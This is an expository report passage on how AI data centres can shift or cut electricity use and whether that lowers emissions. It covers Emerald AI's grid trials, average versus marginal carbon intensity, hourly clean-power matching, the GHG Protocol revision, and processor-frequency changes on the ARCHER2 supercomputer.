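The 2021 paper said that the system would soon also move work between locations, and suggested that it could later support demand response, in which large customers cut their electricity use when supply is tight. In August 2025, Google announced agreements with two American utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce machine-learning work when their grids are under strain. *Data centers can be good citizens* (Sivaram, 2026) reports that Google now has about a gigawatt of demand response across the United States. That figure is the amount by which Google can lower its demand at critical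 times, and does not measure the carbon it saves.

### Emerald AI's trial in Phoenix

Emerald AI sells software called Conductor, which slows or pauses AI jobs when a grid operator asks for a cut in power. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports Conductor's first field trial, on 256 A100 GPUs in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. On 1 and 3 May 2025, the cluster had to spend three hours using 25% less power than its average, while demand on the local utilities' grids was at its peak. It had to reduce its power gradually over 15 minutes and return just as gradually, without a surge afterwards.

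Conductor could lower the power limit on each GPU, pause jobs or give them fewer GPUs. The researchers sorted jobs into four classes by how much average speed they could lose over three to six hours. The table shows each class's share of the GPUs in two of the trial's four job mixes.

| Class | Largest permitted loss of speed | GPUs in a mix with 80% training | GPUs in a mix with 50% training |
|---|---|---|---|
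| Flex 0 | None | 48 | 112 |
| Flex 1 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Flex 2 | 25% | 48 | 32 |
| Flex 3 | 50% | 160 | 112 |

The cluster met the utilities' targets on both days. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, every job stayed within the limit for its class.

Weighted by the number of GPUs in each class, those limits allowed the cluster as a whole to lose 36% of its speed in the mix with more training and 25% in the other. These permitted losses were at least as large, in percentage terms, as the cut in power. The trial showed that Conductor could protect urgent jobs by slowing others, but real customers might not accept a 50% slowdown for so much of their work.

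An A100 normally draws up to 400 W. Limits just below that usually slowed jobs only slightly. Lower limits slowed them more, especially jobs that trained new models from scratch.

The researchers chose the jobs and measured their power needs in advance, which made the cluster easier to control than one running unfamiliar jobs. They also measured power at the GPUs, so the 25% figure may not apply to the whole building, including its cooling.

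### Later trials and the alliance

Conductor had less advance knowledge in a London trial in December 2025. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026) describes five days of tests on a cluster of 96 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs that drew 130 kW. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, and the network company National Grid sent 22 requests to change the cluster's power use, some without warning. Jobs started and stopped at random, and Conductor did not know the schedule.

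These requests included more than 200 power targets, and the cluster met them all. It cut power by 30% within 40 seconds in one test and by 40% in about a minute in another. It also held a 10% cut for more than ten hours while its highest-priority jobs ran at 98.8% of their normal speed. Lower-priority jobs absorbed most of the slowdown.

In one London test, the cluster followed a signal that changed every five minutes, based on the British grid's carbon intensity, and used more power when electricity was cleaner. The test demonstrated precise control of power, but the partners published no estimate of the emissions saved.

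Emerald also tested spatial shifting. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with two clusters of 80 H100s, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago. When the researchers limited power in Ashburn for three hours, the software sent some language-model requests to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW, or about 5% of that cluster's 60 kW. In Ashburn, the average wait for the first token of an answer rose by about 30 milliseconds, which a chatbot user would hardly notice. The requests came from a testing tool and both sites already had the model loaded, so a commercial service with sudden surges in demand could be harder to move.

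These clusters are tiny compared with new AI data centres. Emerald, NVIDIA and the data-centre company Digital Realty planned to open a flexible site of nearly 100 MW in Virginia in late 2026, about 770 times the size of the London cluster. At that scale, the software also has to coordinate with the building's cooling.

Employees of Emerald and its partners wrote the reports on all these trials, and Emerald has a large commercial stake in the results. *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company raised $150 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $1.05 billion. Utilities and EPRI set the power targets in Phoenix and sent the requests in London, which offers some reassurance.

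In September 2026, Emerald, Google and NVIDIA founded the AI Energy Management Alliance. Its 18 members include the AI company Anthropic, National Grid and the power producers AES and NRG. Sivaram, Emerald's founder and chief executive, announced it in a *Fortune* opinion article, which is therefore advocacy by one of the alliance's sponsors. He argues that data centres that agree to limit their demand at critical times should get larger grid connections sooner. The alliance accepts any method of limiting demand. NVIDIA's announcement, *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026), lists shifting computing work, discharging batteries and using generators paired with the data centre.

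### Relieving the peak and cutting emissions

Grid operators need demand to fall when it comes close to what power stations and lines can supply. Emissions depend on which power stations are running. Relieving the grid and cutting emissions can call for the same action, for instance if an operator would otherwise start an inefficient gas plant to meet an evening peak, but the two aims can also conflict.

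Suppose demand peaks on a hot afternoon, when solar panels still supply much of the electricity and the grid's carbon intensity is 300 g/kWh. A data centre that normally draws 1 MW cuts its power by 25% for three hours and does the delayed work at night, when carbon intensity is 450 g/kWh. This reduces demand on the grid by 250 kW during the peak, but moving 750 kWh to the night raises the data centre's calculated emissions by about 110 kg.

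An operator can pursue lower carbon and lower peak power together, as Google's system did by giving weight to both. Including peak power helps to keep work from crowding into the cleanest hours, but it also reduces the carbon saving.

The aims also differ in how often they require action. Colangelo and colleagues cite estimates that American grids could take up to 100 GW of new data centres if these cut their power by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year. Those hours are 2.3% of the year, and the cuts would affect only about 0.6% of the data centres' annual electricity use, so even making all of the affected electricity carbon-free would hardly change their operational emissions. Data centres would have to delay work much more often to make large carbon savings.

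Some ways of relieving the grid increase emissions directly. Data centres can switch to backup generators, but most of these burn fossil fuels (*Easing Data Centre Integration in Europe*, 2026). Permanent gas plants are a larger concern. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) finds that on-site gas power is more carbon-intensive than grid electricity in the markets where companies are building it. BloombergNEF estimates that building and running every gas plant announced for US data-centre sites would add emissions equal to 10% of the US power sector's 2025 total.

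Flexible computing could reduce emissions indirectly if it lets a data centre connect to the grid instead of building its own gas plant. It could also raise total emissions by allowing companies to open more data centres sooner. Parker says that getting more out of existing infrastructure reduces environmental impacts per watt, but faster connections are also meant to increase total power use.

### How much capacity could shift

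The trials show what a cluster with suitable work can do, but not how many clusters have such work. In October 2026, the energy think tank Ember estimated in *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention* that only about 3% of the world's data-centre capacity will be able to take part in load shifting by 2030. In seven of the nine large markets it studied, shifting could reduce peak electricity demand by less than 0.6%.

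The estimate depends mostly on what data centres will be used for in 2030. Ember expects about 87% of capacity to serve cloud customers, company IT and AI inference, and assumes that this work must respond to users instantly and cannot easily be paused or moved. That leaves about 13% for everything else, including AI training. If all the flexibility comes from this remainder, a little under a quarter of it would have to shift to reach the 3%, which is similar to the 25% cut in Phoenix.

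Data on what data centres run are scarce, and Ember's *Data centres for grids* takes its assumptions from earlier publications. Its assumption about inference is probably too strict, given how much offline work Li and colleagues found in two generative AI services. If AI inference made up 30% of all data-centre capacity in 2030 and operators could delay a fifth of it, the share of capacity that could shift would rise from 3% to 9%. Cloud and company IT include some batch work too, although a cloud provider often cannot tell which of its customers' jobs can wait.

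Developers are more optimistic because they start from flexible jobs. Williams and colleagues argue that training can slow down or pause at points where the software saves its progress, and that live inference can move to another region. Emerald's job mixes in Phoenix suited this approach because training and fine-tuning made up 50% to 90% of the work. The mixes also included enough flexible jobs to meet the target even when much of the inference had to run at full speed.

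Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* that live requests generally cannot wait. Sending them elsewhere requires a second site with spare GPUs, which a company with a single data centre does not have. Ember's low estimate for the whole industry is therefore compatible with Emerald's large cuts on selected clusters.

The alliance's hopes also depend on on-site generation, which Ember found could relieve the grid about five times as much as load shifting, according to EcoPortal's *La autogeneración de energía en centros de datos* (2026). Ember cautions that the benefits depend on what companies build. Gas turbines and solar-charged batteries could provide the same relief with very different emissions.

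### What an idle accelerator costs

The owner of a job that can wait may still not want to delay it, because accelerators are expensive and lose value quickly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the hourly cost of a GPU bought for 120,000 yuan and used for three years. Depreciation comes to $0.64, electricity to $0.08 and maintenance to $0.06, so electricity is about a tenth of the total. The GPU's owner bears the depreciation even when the GPU is idle.

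The computing an idle GPU could have done may be worth more than that. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses an H100 rental price of $2.40 an hour as a lower bound on the value of the GPU's computing. It puts the average power of a server with eight H100s at 7.3 kW. With a PUE of 1.2 and electricity at $0.08 per kWh, each GPU uses about 9 cents of electricity an hour. At the rental price, its computing is worth about 27 times as much as that electricity.

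Pausing the 64-GPU training run from the worked example for six hours would leave 384 GPU-hours unused, worth about $920. Doing that work later on electricity that was 200 g/kWh cleaner would save about 92 kg of emissions. This comes to $10,000 per tonne avoided, compared with the €70 carbon price used earlier. The actual cost per tonne would be even higher because idle GPUs still draw some power.

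This calculation applies only if the GPUs would otherwise have been busy. On a half-empty cluster, the delayed job can use hours that would otherwise go unused, so the operator loses little, though the user still has to wait. But operators try to keep their clusters full, and the fuller a cluster is, the less room they have to delay jobs.

Slowing GPUs down can be cheaper than stopping them. *Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets* (2026) simulated a year of scheduling across several sites, keeping the amount of completed work constant. Coordinated scheduling cut energy costs by 6.3%, and more than half of the saving came from spreading work across spare GPUs at lower power. At 46% of its maximum power, a GPU took only about 1.2 times as long to answer a request. Moving work to hours with cheaper electricity contributed 2.3 percentage points of the saving, and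 moving it between sites contributed 0.2.

The total saving was $2.50 per megawatt-hour, or about 0.3 cents per GPU-hour in the worked example. For training, the gain from lower power limits was under 1%, because the runs already used all the GPUs they could. An operator would therefore have little financial reason to delay a training run for cheaper electricity, which is often also cleaner.

An earlier grid connection is worth far more than the computing lost by occasionally cutting power use. If a 25% cut in power reduces computing by the same proportion, 200 hours of cuts a year would lose 50 GPU-hours per GPU, or $120 at the H100 rental price. Connecting a year sooner makes up to 8,760 GPU-hours available per GPU, worth about $21,000 before expenses. Pausing a busy GPU for six hours every day to avoid carbon-intensive electricity would lose about $5,300 a year and would not, by itself,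 bring the connection forward. Data-centre companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to use less power occasionally when grid demand peaks, but not to wait for cleaner electricity every day.

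## Whether moving work lowers emissions on the grid

Most simulations of spatial shifting use average carbon intensities. If a job moves to Sweden, they assign it the Swedish average of 16 g/kWh. But Sweden's hydropower and nuclear plants don't necessarily generate more when a job arrives. Sweden exports electricity, so it may export a little less instead, and a gas plant in Germany may generate more to make up the difference.

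At Sweden's average intensity, the electricity for the 64-GPU training run has a footprint of 295 kg. But if a gas plant emitting 400 g/kWh supplies the extra electricity, the job causes 7,370 kg of emissions. If a similar gas plant would have supplied the job in its original location, moving it does not lower emissions.

Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, may be an example of this. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that the state's utilities almost doubled their coal generation in 2025 to serve data centres, and that Pennsylvania and West Virginia also burned more coal. Data centres are probably not the only cause, since coal generation rose in nearly every state outside the West that year.

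### Two grids and opposite recommendations

Suppose a company has a batch job that needs 1 MWh of electricity tonight and can run on either of two unconnected grids. The northern grid has the same mix as the earlier example, 80% hydropower and 20% gas, and its hydropower plants are at full output. The southern grid gets half its electricity from coal and half from wind. The night is windy, the coal plants can't reduce their output further without shutting down, and the grid operator has told wind farms to generate less than they could.

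Counting only emissions at the power station, gas emits 400 g/kWh, coal emits 1,000, and hydropower and wind emit nothing.

| Where the job runs | Footprint using average intensity | What supplies the extra electricity | Emissions the job adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 kg | Gas plants | 400 kg |
| South | 500 kg | Wind farms with output to spare | 0 kg |

A scheduler that uses average intensity sends the job north and reports a saving of 420 kg, but the move actually raises emissions by 400 kg. A scheduler that uses marginal intensity sends the job south instead.

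The better choice also depends on how much work the company moves. If the southern wind farms have only 20 MWh to spare and the company sends 50 MWh of work there, the marginal intensity is zero for only the first 20 MWh. Coal plants have to supply the other 30 MWh, which emits 30 tonnes. Running all of the work in the north would have added only 20 tonnes.

### The case for each signal

Chen and Zong use marginal intensity in their simulator because, in their view, it describes the effect of a decision. They cite comparisons in which average intensity misled schedulers.

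Average intensity is better suited to dividing a grid's emissions among its customers. If all customers on the northern grid calculated their footprints with the average of 80 g/kWh, the footprints would add up to the grid's actual emissions, whereas the marginal figure of 400 g/kWh would give a total five times too high.

Average intensity is also much easier to check. In *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity*, Wiesner and Kao (2025) point out that anyone can calculate it from public generation data. Marginal intensity depends on which power station responded to a small change in demand, which they note nobody can observe. That response depends on markets, limits on power lines and decisions by many separate companies. Data suppliers therefore estimate marginal intensity with models trained on past prices and grid behaviour, and the results can differ drastically between models. WattTime,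 a non-profit that supplies such estimates, acknowledges that it is hard to tell which model is most accurate without a true value to compare them with.

These problems have already affected practice. Wiesner and colleagues examined marginal data from the supplier electricityMap for their 2021 simulations but judged them too uncertain to use. Radovanović and colleagues used average data in Google's scheduler. The supplier, now called Electricity Maps, has since stopped supporting marginal intensity. Neither Electricity Maps nor WattTime is neutral, since each supplies the kind of data it recommends.

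The estimated saving from a move can depend on whether it is calculated with marginal or average carbon intensity. In the comparison of Microsoft's cloud regions, which used marginal intensities, training BERT in France instead of the central United States cut emissions by a little over half. With average intensities of 57 g/kWh for France and 369 g/kWh for the United States, the cut would be about 85%. This comparison is rough because the averages come from different years and cover whole countries, but emissions are lower in France by either measure.

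Marginal intensity is also harder to use for scheduling. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* estimates savings for the same research jobs with both signals. Average intensity followed a similar pattern on the two days it compares, 20 and 27 January 2023, but marginal intensity varied significantly. Scheduling can take advantage of the usually low average intensity at midday, but marginal intensity may have no such regular pattern.

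*Learning-Augmented Competitive Algorithms for Spatiotemporal Online Allocation with Deadline Constraints* (2024) tested scheduling algorithms on marginal carbon intensity data for nine Amazon cloud regions, using jobs with deadlines of 12 to 48 hours. WattTime's marginal forecasts were less accurate than the forecasts used in the tests with average intensities, probably because marginal forecasting requires predicting which hours wind or solar power will go to waste. The comparison is not quite fair, because the tests with averages used artificial forecasts and the marginal tests used real ones. Still, the earlier finding that forecast errors reduce savings only modestly came from average intensities and may not hold for marginal ones.

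Some signals fall between the two. *Synergies between AI Computing and Power Systems* (2025) applies four signals to flexible data centres on a standard test grid. One of them, flow-traced intensity, is an average that tracks electricity across borders, so a grid's figure includes emissions from the coal power it imports. It does not capture the drop in a clean grid's exports when new demand is added there.

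### Surplus power, batteries and crowded lines

Wiesner and Kao do not think schedulers should rely on averages either. They propose that grid operators publish excess power, the electricity that power stations could supply at a given moment but nobody is using. Schedulers could then work out how much work to move as well as where to send it. In the two-grid example, a scheduler with data on the 20 MWh of spare wind would have sent 20 MWh of work south and kept the other 30 MWh in the north, adding 12 tonnes of emissions instead of 20 or 30.

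They illustrate the idea with one day on an imaginary grid of solar, coal and gas plants. The grid has more solar power than it can use from 08:10 to 14:30, and both excess power and marginal intensity favour running jobs then. There is also a surplus from 03:00 to 08:00, because the coal plants are too slow to reduce their output. Marginal intensity is high in those hours, so a scheduler that follows it would wait, even though running a job immediately would add no emissions.

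This objection to marginal intensity is weaker than it first appears. If a job uses coal power that would otherwise go to waste, its true marginal emissions are zero. The example shows that estimates based on the type of plant can be wrong, but excess power is also a way of measuring what happens at the margin. Wiesner and Kao agree that some kind of marginal measure is necessary. Excess power is already a practical measure in some places. California's grid operator publishes how much wind and solar output it turns away each hour and why, and Great Britain and Australia have similar data.

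Batteries complicate all of these signals. Suppose a grid has plenty of solar power at midday, but batteries are storing the surplus for the evening. A job that uses 1 kWh at midday leaves 1 kWh less for the batteries. If they lose 15% of what they store, they supply 0.85 kWh less in the evening, and a gas plant emits 340 g making up the difference. The job therefore causes almost as much carbon to be emitted as if it had run directly on gas. Hydropower with a reservoir works in much the same way, because using water to generate electricity today leaves less for tomorrow.

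Location within a grid matters too. When power lines are full, the operator has to turn down wind farms on one side of the bottleneck and turn up other plants on the other side. Scottish wind farms often reduce their output for this reason while gas plants in England increase theirs. At those times, a job in Scotland could use wind power that would otherwise go to waste, while the same job in London would add to the gas burned, even though Britain's average carbon intensity is the same for both.

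However, surplus power is rarely available all year. Suppose a data centre that draws 100 MW opens beside wind farms that have electricity to spare for 1,500 hours a year. If it runs constantly and gas supplies the remaining 7,260 hours, it causes about 290,000 tonnes of emissions a year, compared with 350,000 tonnes if gas supplied every hour. If it ran only on surplus wind, its GPUs would be idle 83% of the time. At the H100 rental price of $2.40 an hour used earlier, the lost computing would be worth about $17,000 per GPU each year.

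### From one job to a new data centre

Suppliers estimate marginal intensity by assuming that the set of power stations is fixed. That is reasonable for a job that lasts a few hours, but a data centre runs for decades, and its demand can lead energy companies to build new plants or keep old ones open. The marginal intensity on the day it opens may therefore be as poor a guide to its lifetime emissions as the average intensity.

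A 100 MW data centre uses 876 GWh a year. The table gives its emissions over 15 years on the northern grid under different assumptions about how the electricity supply responds.

| How the grid responds | Emissions over 15 years |
|---|---|
| All plants increase their output equally (average intensity) | 1.1 million tonnes |
| Gas plants supply it for 5 years, then new wind and storage | 1.8 million tonnes |
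| Gas plants supply it throughout | 5.3 million tonnes |
| An old coal plant stays open for 5 years, then a new gas plant supplies it | 7.9 million tonnes |

The short-run marginal figure is 5.3 million tonnes. It is too high if the new demand pays for wind farms, and too low if that demand delays the closure of a coal plant.

Forecasts for the United States suggest that the early years will be the dirtiest. Rhodium Group, a research firm, modelled a scenario with high demand from data centres. In that scenario, equipment shortages, long connection queues and slow permits prevent companies from building much new supply before 2030, so existing gas and coal plants run more. By 2035, wind and solar make up most of the new capacity if conditions favour clean energy, but if gas is cheap and clean equipment is expensive, companies mostly build gas plants and emissions rise.

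Letting data centres shift their electricity demand doesn't always lower emissions. Senga, Wang and Knittel (2026) modelled how this flexibility would affect grid operation and investment in power stations. It lowered costs in every scenario by moving demand away from peak hours, but its effect on emissions varied. Flatter demand makes it easier to use wind and solar power, but it also lets plants that run around the clock, such as coal plants, sell more electricity. Flexibility therefore cut emissions most where renewables had a large share, and could raise them where the share was small.

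A British government analysis concluded that data centres would cause negligible emissions even if they expanded rapidly. Carbon Brief's *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher* finds that emissions could be far above the government's figures if gas plants generate even a small part of their electricity. The data centres could run entirely on low-carbon power, but only if energy companies build enough low-carbon plants in time.

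### Gas plants built for data centres

For a data centre with its own gas plant, the choice between average and marginal grid intensity does not matter. Its electricity is about as carbon-intensive at noon as at midnight, even if the regional grid is clean.

American companies have proposed 99 gas plants for data centres, with a total capacity of 126 GW. At typical running rates, the plants would emit about 318 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to a Bloomberg estimate (Day and Chediak, 2026, *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*) quoted in *Data Center Emissions* (Nelder, 2026). The American power industry emitted 1,485 million tonnes in 2025. If the plants ran at full output all year, they would add as much as a third to that total.

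The full-output figure implies an intensity of about 450 g/kWh, roughly 45% higher than the 310 g/kWh estimated earlier for large American data centres.

The national totals are much less certain. BloombergNEF's estimate, given earlier, is 10% of the power sector's emissions, half of Day and Chediak's figure. The estimates depend on which proposals count and how many hours the plants run. Nelder cites a larger count by Global Energy Monitor, which finds 189 GW of gas capacity tied to data centres. He scales the emissions up to 447 million tonnes, though the correct result is 477 million. He notes that developers have proposed the same project in several places while looking for the best deal, so some of these plants are duplicates.

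Techstrong's *Big Tech Was Green Until AI Needed a Few More Gigawatts* (2026) counts about 90 GW of announced on-site generation at American data centres, of which about 2 GW is operating. One Texas site, GW Ranch, has permits for 7.65 GW of gas capacity, none of which has been built yet.

### Reporting clean power while the local grid burns gas

Companies can report near-zero market-based emissions on any grid by buying certificates, which wind and solar farms can sell separately from the electricity, one for each megawatt-hour. The certificates only have to cover a company's annual use, so they may be for electricity generated at a different hour from when the company used power, and sometimes on a different grid.

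For example, a data centre might draw a steady 10 MW, or 240 MWh a day. Its operator has a contract with a solar farm that generates 30 MW for eight hours a day, which is also 240 MWh. On an annual basis, the solar power matches all of the data centre's use. But the farm generates during only eight hours of the day, when the data centre uses 80 MWh, a third of its daily total. If gas plants supply the other 160 MWh, they emit 64 tonnes of CO2 a day.

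The solar farm also generates 160 MWh at midday that the data centre can't use. If that electricity replaces gas power elsewhere on the grid, it avoids 64 tonnes, and the company's claim of zero fairly describes the net effect. If the grid already has more midday solar power than it can use, the extra output avoids no emissions. The claim also depends on whether the solar farm exists because of the contract. If the developer would have built it anyway, the company has only paid for the right to count the farm's output as its own.

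The GHG Protocol, which writes the most widely used rules for corporate emissions reports, acknowledges that companies can now report zero emissions using certificates that may do nothing to lower emissions on the grid.

Google's average carbon intensity for 2023 depends heavily on the accounting method. It was 366 g/kWh on a location basis, 135 g/kWh on a market basis, and 212 g/kWh if clean power counts only when it comes from the same grid and hour. About two-thirds of the reduction from Google's contracts therefore remains under hourly local matching. At these averages, electricity for the 64-GPU training run would have a footprint of 6.7 tonnes on a location basis, 3.9 tonnes with hourly local matching and 2.5 tonnes on a market basis.

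### What hourly matching changes

A company that matches its use hour by hour can't cover the night with solar power alone. It has to buy wind power and storage as well, or use less electricity when its own supplies are low. In the solar example, increasing the data centre's power use by 10% for the eight sunny hours and lowering it by 5% for the rest of the day raises the matched share only from 33% to 37%.

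Riepin, Brown and Zavala (2024), in *Spatio-temporal load shifting for truly clean computing*, modelled a company that matches all its electricity with clean power every hour. Their model divides the European power system into 37 zones and calculates which plants to build and run for the lowest total cost. Each data centre's clean power must come from new plants in its own zone. The company can store surplus power but can't sell it. It can also delay work within the day or send it to another of its data centres.

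Under these rules, the company can't use any electricity from the ordinary grid, because the local mix almost always includes some fossil power. Its scheduler therefore follows the output of the company's own wind and solar farms rather than the grid's carbon intensity. The model sends work to places with better wind or sun, making use of the different weather at distant sites and the different times at which the sun peaks in the east and west.

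Each additional percentage point of flexible load lowered the cost of clean power by about €1.29 per MWh. At 10% flexible load, the saving is around €13 per MWh, about five times the $2.50 saved in the earlier simulation of scheduling by electricity prices. Hourly matching gives companies a stronger financial reason to shift work, but still not a very strong one. For the 64-GPU run, the saving is about €240 over ten days, far less than the $920 of computing lost by pausing busy GPUs for six hours.

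The benefit for the grid depends heavily on the requirement that the power come from new plants. If a company could match its hourly electricity use with power from old hydropower plants, it would report the same result, but other customers would have less hydropower to claim.

### The revision of the GHG Protocol

The current rules for purchased electricity, the Scope 2 Guidance, date from 2015. They require companies to report on a location basis and, where they have contracts, also on a market basis. A public consultation on changing the rules ran from October 2025 to January 2026. Under the proposal, large organisations would have to match their electricity use with clean power every hour, and that power would have to come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it. Smaller organisations could continue to match annually, and a separate clause would protect existing long-term contracts.

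GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports nearly 1,100 responses and low support for both requirements. According to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*, 22% of all respondents but only 12% of businesses strongly favoured hourly matching. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of the responses, so the result largely reflects the views of those who would have to do the extra work or advise on it. They mainly objected that the rule would discourage companies from buying clean energy.

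GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), the minutes of a July 2026 meeting, describes two competing theories of what makes companies' clean power purchases useful. One is that companies cut emissions by paying for new clean power at the place and time they use electricity. The other is that simple annual matching with few geographical limits attracts more buyers, and so puts more money into renewable energy worldwide. The first theory is more convincing where midday solar power is already plentiful, because another solar contract does little to cut evening emissions. The second is stronger for a coal-heavy grid with little solar power, where almost any new panel replaces coal power.

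In an informal poll at that meeting, a supermajority of the board supported developing two market-based measures, each allowing different claims. The board has not decided whether companies would have to report both. Trellis reports that the working group planned to meet again in September, and that a draft combining all the organisation's corporate rules is due in the second quarter of 2027. Business Renewables Centre-Canada expects the next public consultation in the same quarter. The 2015 rules remain in force until then.

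The proposed changes to location-based accounting could matter more for scheduling. Suppose a grid averages 300 g/kWh over the year, with 400 g/kWh in the evening and 150 g/kWh at midday. Moving 1 MWh of work from evening to midday saves 250 kg according to the hourly averages. A company that multiplies its yearly electricity use by the yearly average would report no saving. The proposal would require companies to use the most precise figures that are free, public and credible. Some respondents wanted reports to reflect such shifts, while others doubted that the shifts reduce real emissions much.

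The electricity rules do not yet include marginal figures. GHG Protocol's *Summary of ISB Meeting* (2026) records that in July 2025 the board declined to put routine reporting of marginal emissions to public consultation. It passed the idea to another working group, which is now developing a separate statement of the effects of companies' actions. WattTime's executive director, Gavin McCormick, told Trellis that such reporting could be cheaper and do more for the climate than hourly matching. It would give a company credit for building solar farms on a coal-heavy grid even if it had no data centres there.

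Other standards are moving in the same direction more cautiously. The Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses companies' climate goals, has made hourly matching optional for now, according to Trellis. But Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* that the initiative will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation each hour. This would let customers distinguish data-centre operators with round-the-clock clean power from those that rely on midday solar certificates.

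### The clean AI pledge at COP31

Governments have addressed the issue in much more general terms. On 16 November 2026, at the COP31 climate talks in Türkiye, the hosts and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched a pledge on AI. LAist's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026) covered both the launch and the Harvard survey of large American data centres.

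Signatories to COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* agree to run AI more sustainably, for example by increasing the share of data centres that use "zero- and low-emission energy". They also agree to manage hardware responsibly, support reporting on AI's environmental effects, and help developing countries use AI for climate action. An annex lets governments choose additional commitments, including one to progressively require AI operators to use zero- and low-emission energy.

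ITU (2026) presents these as measurable actions, tracked yearly until 2030 to ensure accountability. But the pledge is voluntary, creates no new obligations, and only invites signatories to review their collective progress each year. Three weeks before the launch, World Resources Institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026) had called for more than ambition.

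For data centres, the main gap in the clean energy commitments is the lack of a rule for matching clean energy to electricity use. A government could require operators to run on clean power yet accept annual certificates as proof, even if gas plants supplied the data centres every night.

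## What research computing services can change: audits, tests and interviews

Universities also use renewable contracts to report zero emissions from electricity. King's College London's *Green computing* gives zero for the university's shared cluster, and the reported figure for ARCHER2, the British national supercomputer in Edinburgh, was also zero. Under this method, saving electricity doesn't reduce a university's reported emissions. The calculations below therefore use the average carbon intensity of the local grid.

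Both are high-performance computing (HPC) services, meaning a shared cluster or supercomputer and the staff who run it and help researchers use it. Researchers decide what to compute and usually which software to use. The service decides what hardware to buy, where to put it, how fast the processors run by default and which queued jobs run first. It can also tell users how much carbon their jobs emit and teach them to emit less.

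### Buying and siting a supercomputer

ARCHER2 had 5,860 servers, or nodes, nearly all with ordinary processors rather than GPUs. More than 3,000 researchers used it, mainly for simulations in fields such as materials science and climate modelling. *Estimating emissions from ARCHER2* (Turner, 2024) put the machine's embodied emissions at 7,320 tonnes, or 1,220 tonnes a year over a six-year life. A training lesson from Carpentries Incubator, an open collection of teaching materials, estimates that the machine and its cooling used about 27 GWh of electricity a year. The table combines the embodied emissions and electricity figures for three types of British regional grid.

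| Carbon intensity of the grid | Operational emissions per year | Embodied emissions per year | Embodied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 g/kWh | 815 tonnes | 1,220 tonnes | 60% |
| 120 g/kWh | 3,260 tonnes | 1,220 tonnes | 27% |
| 250 g/kWh | 6,790 tonnes | 1,220 tonnes | 15% |

Hardware and electricity contribute equally to the footprint when the grid emits about 45 g/kWh. The lesson lists southern Scotland among the regions that averaged 22–48 g/kWh in 2024, so hardware caused between about half and two-thirds of ARCHER2's footprint that year. In South Wales or south-west England, at around 250 g/kWh, the same machine would have emitted about 6,000 tonnes more each year. Because these regions share one national grid, their averages probably overstate how much the choice of location affects total British emissions, except when Scottish wind power would otherwise go to waste.

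In *Emissions and energy efficiency on large-scale high performance computing facilities*, Jackson, Simpson and Turner (2023) turn this balance into advice for operators. Where the grid's carbon intensity is below 30 g/kWh, a service should get as much work as it can out of each node for as long as possible. Above 100 g/kWh, it should save electricity even if jobs run more slowly. In between, it has to balance the two aims.

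A service makes these choices only once every several years. ARCHER2's user documentation gave 20 November 2026 as its closing date, and EPCC (2025), the Edinburgh centre that ran it, hoped to install a successor by mid-2027 with £750 million of government funding. Turner notes that manufacturers provide little good data on embodied emissions, and the true value of his 1,100 kg per node figure could be nearer 900 kg. A service has the most power to demand better data just before a purchase that large.

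### Slower processors on ARCHER2

In May 2022, EPCC changed a firmware setting on ARCHER2's nodes, which lowered the average power of the computing cabinets from 3,220 to 3,010 kW and slowed test programs by 1% at most. That December, when Britain feared winter power shortages, EPCC wanted to save more electricity without asking users to do anything, so it cut the default processor frequency from 2.25 GHz, with automatic boosts above that, to 2.0 GHz. Average power fell to 2,530 kW, 21% lower than before the two changes.

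Lower processor frequencies save energy because many scientific programs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and a faster processor doesn't shorten that wait. But in tests by ARCHER2 (2022), programs used more energy at 1.5 GHz than at 2.0 GHz because they took so much longer to finish.

Slower jobs also occupy nodes for longer, so each job accounts for a larger share of the machine's embodied emissions. As with replacing a chip, lowering the frequency reduces a job's footprint only if the grid's carbon intensity is above a break-even value. That value is the extra embodied emissions divided by the electricity saved.

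Jackson and colleagues measured the speed and energy use of seven programs at both frequency settings. The break-evens in the table assume that each node-hour adds 23 g of embodied emissions, as in Turner's tools, and that a busy node draws 0.51 kW at the higher frequency.

| Program | Speed lost | Energy saved | Break-even carbon intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VASP | 5% | 12% | 20 g/kWh |
| ONETEP | 8% | 18% | 22 g/kWh |
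| CASTEP | 7% | 12% | 28 g/kWh |
| Nektar++ | 20% | 20% | 56 g/kWh |
| CP2K | 9% | 7% | 64 g/kWh |
| GROMACS | 17% | 8% | 115 g/kWh |
| LAMMPS | 26% | 8% | 198 g/kWh |

On a coal-heavy grid, the lower frequency reduces emissions for all seven. In southern Scotland, it reduces emissions slightly at best for the first three and increases them for the other four. EPCC's exceptions fit this pattern fairly well. EPCC automatically restored the higher frequency for programs it expected to lose more than 10% of their speed, and users could change the setting for any job.

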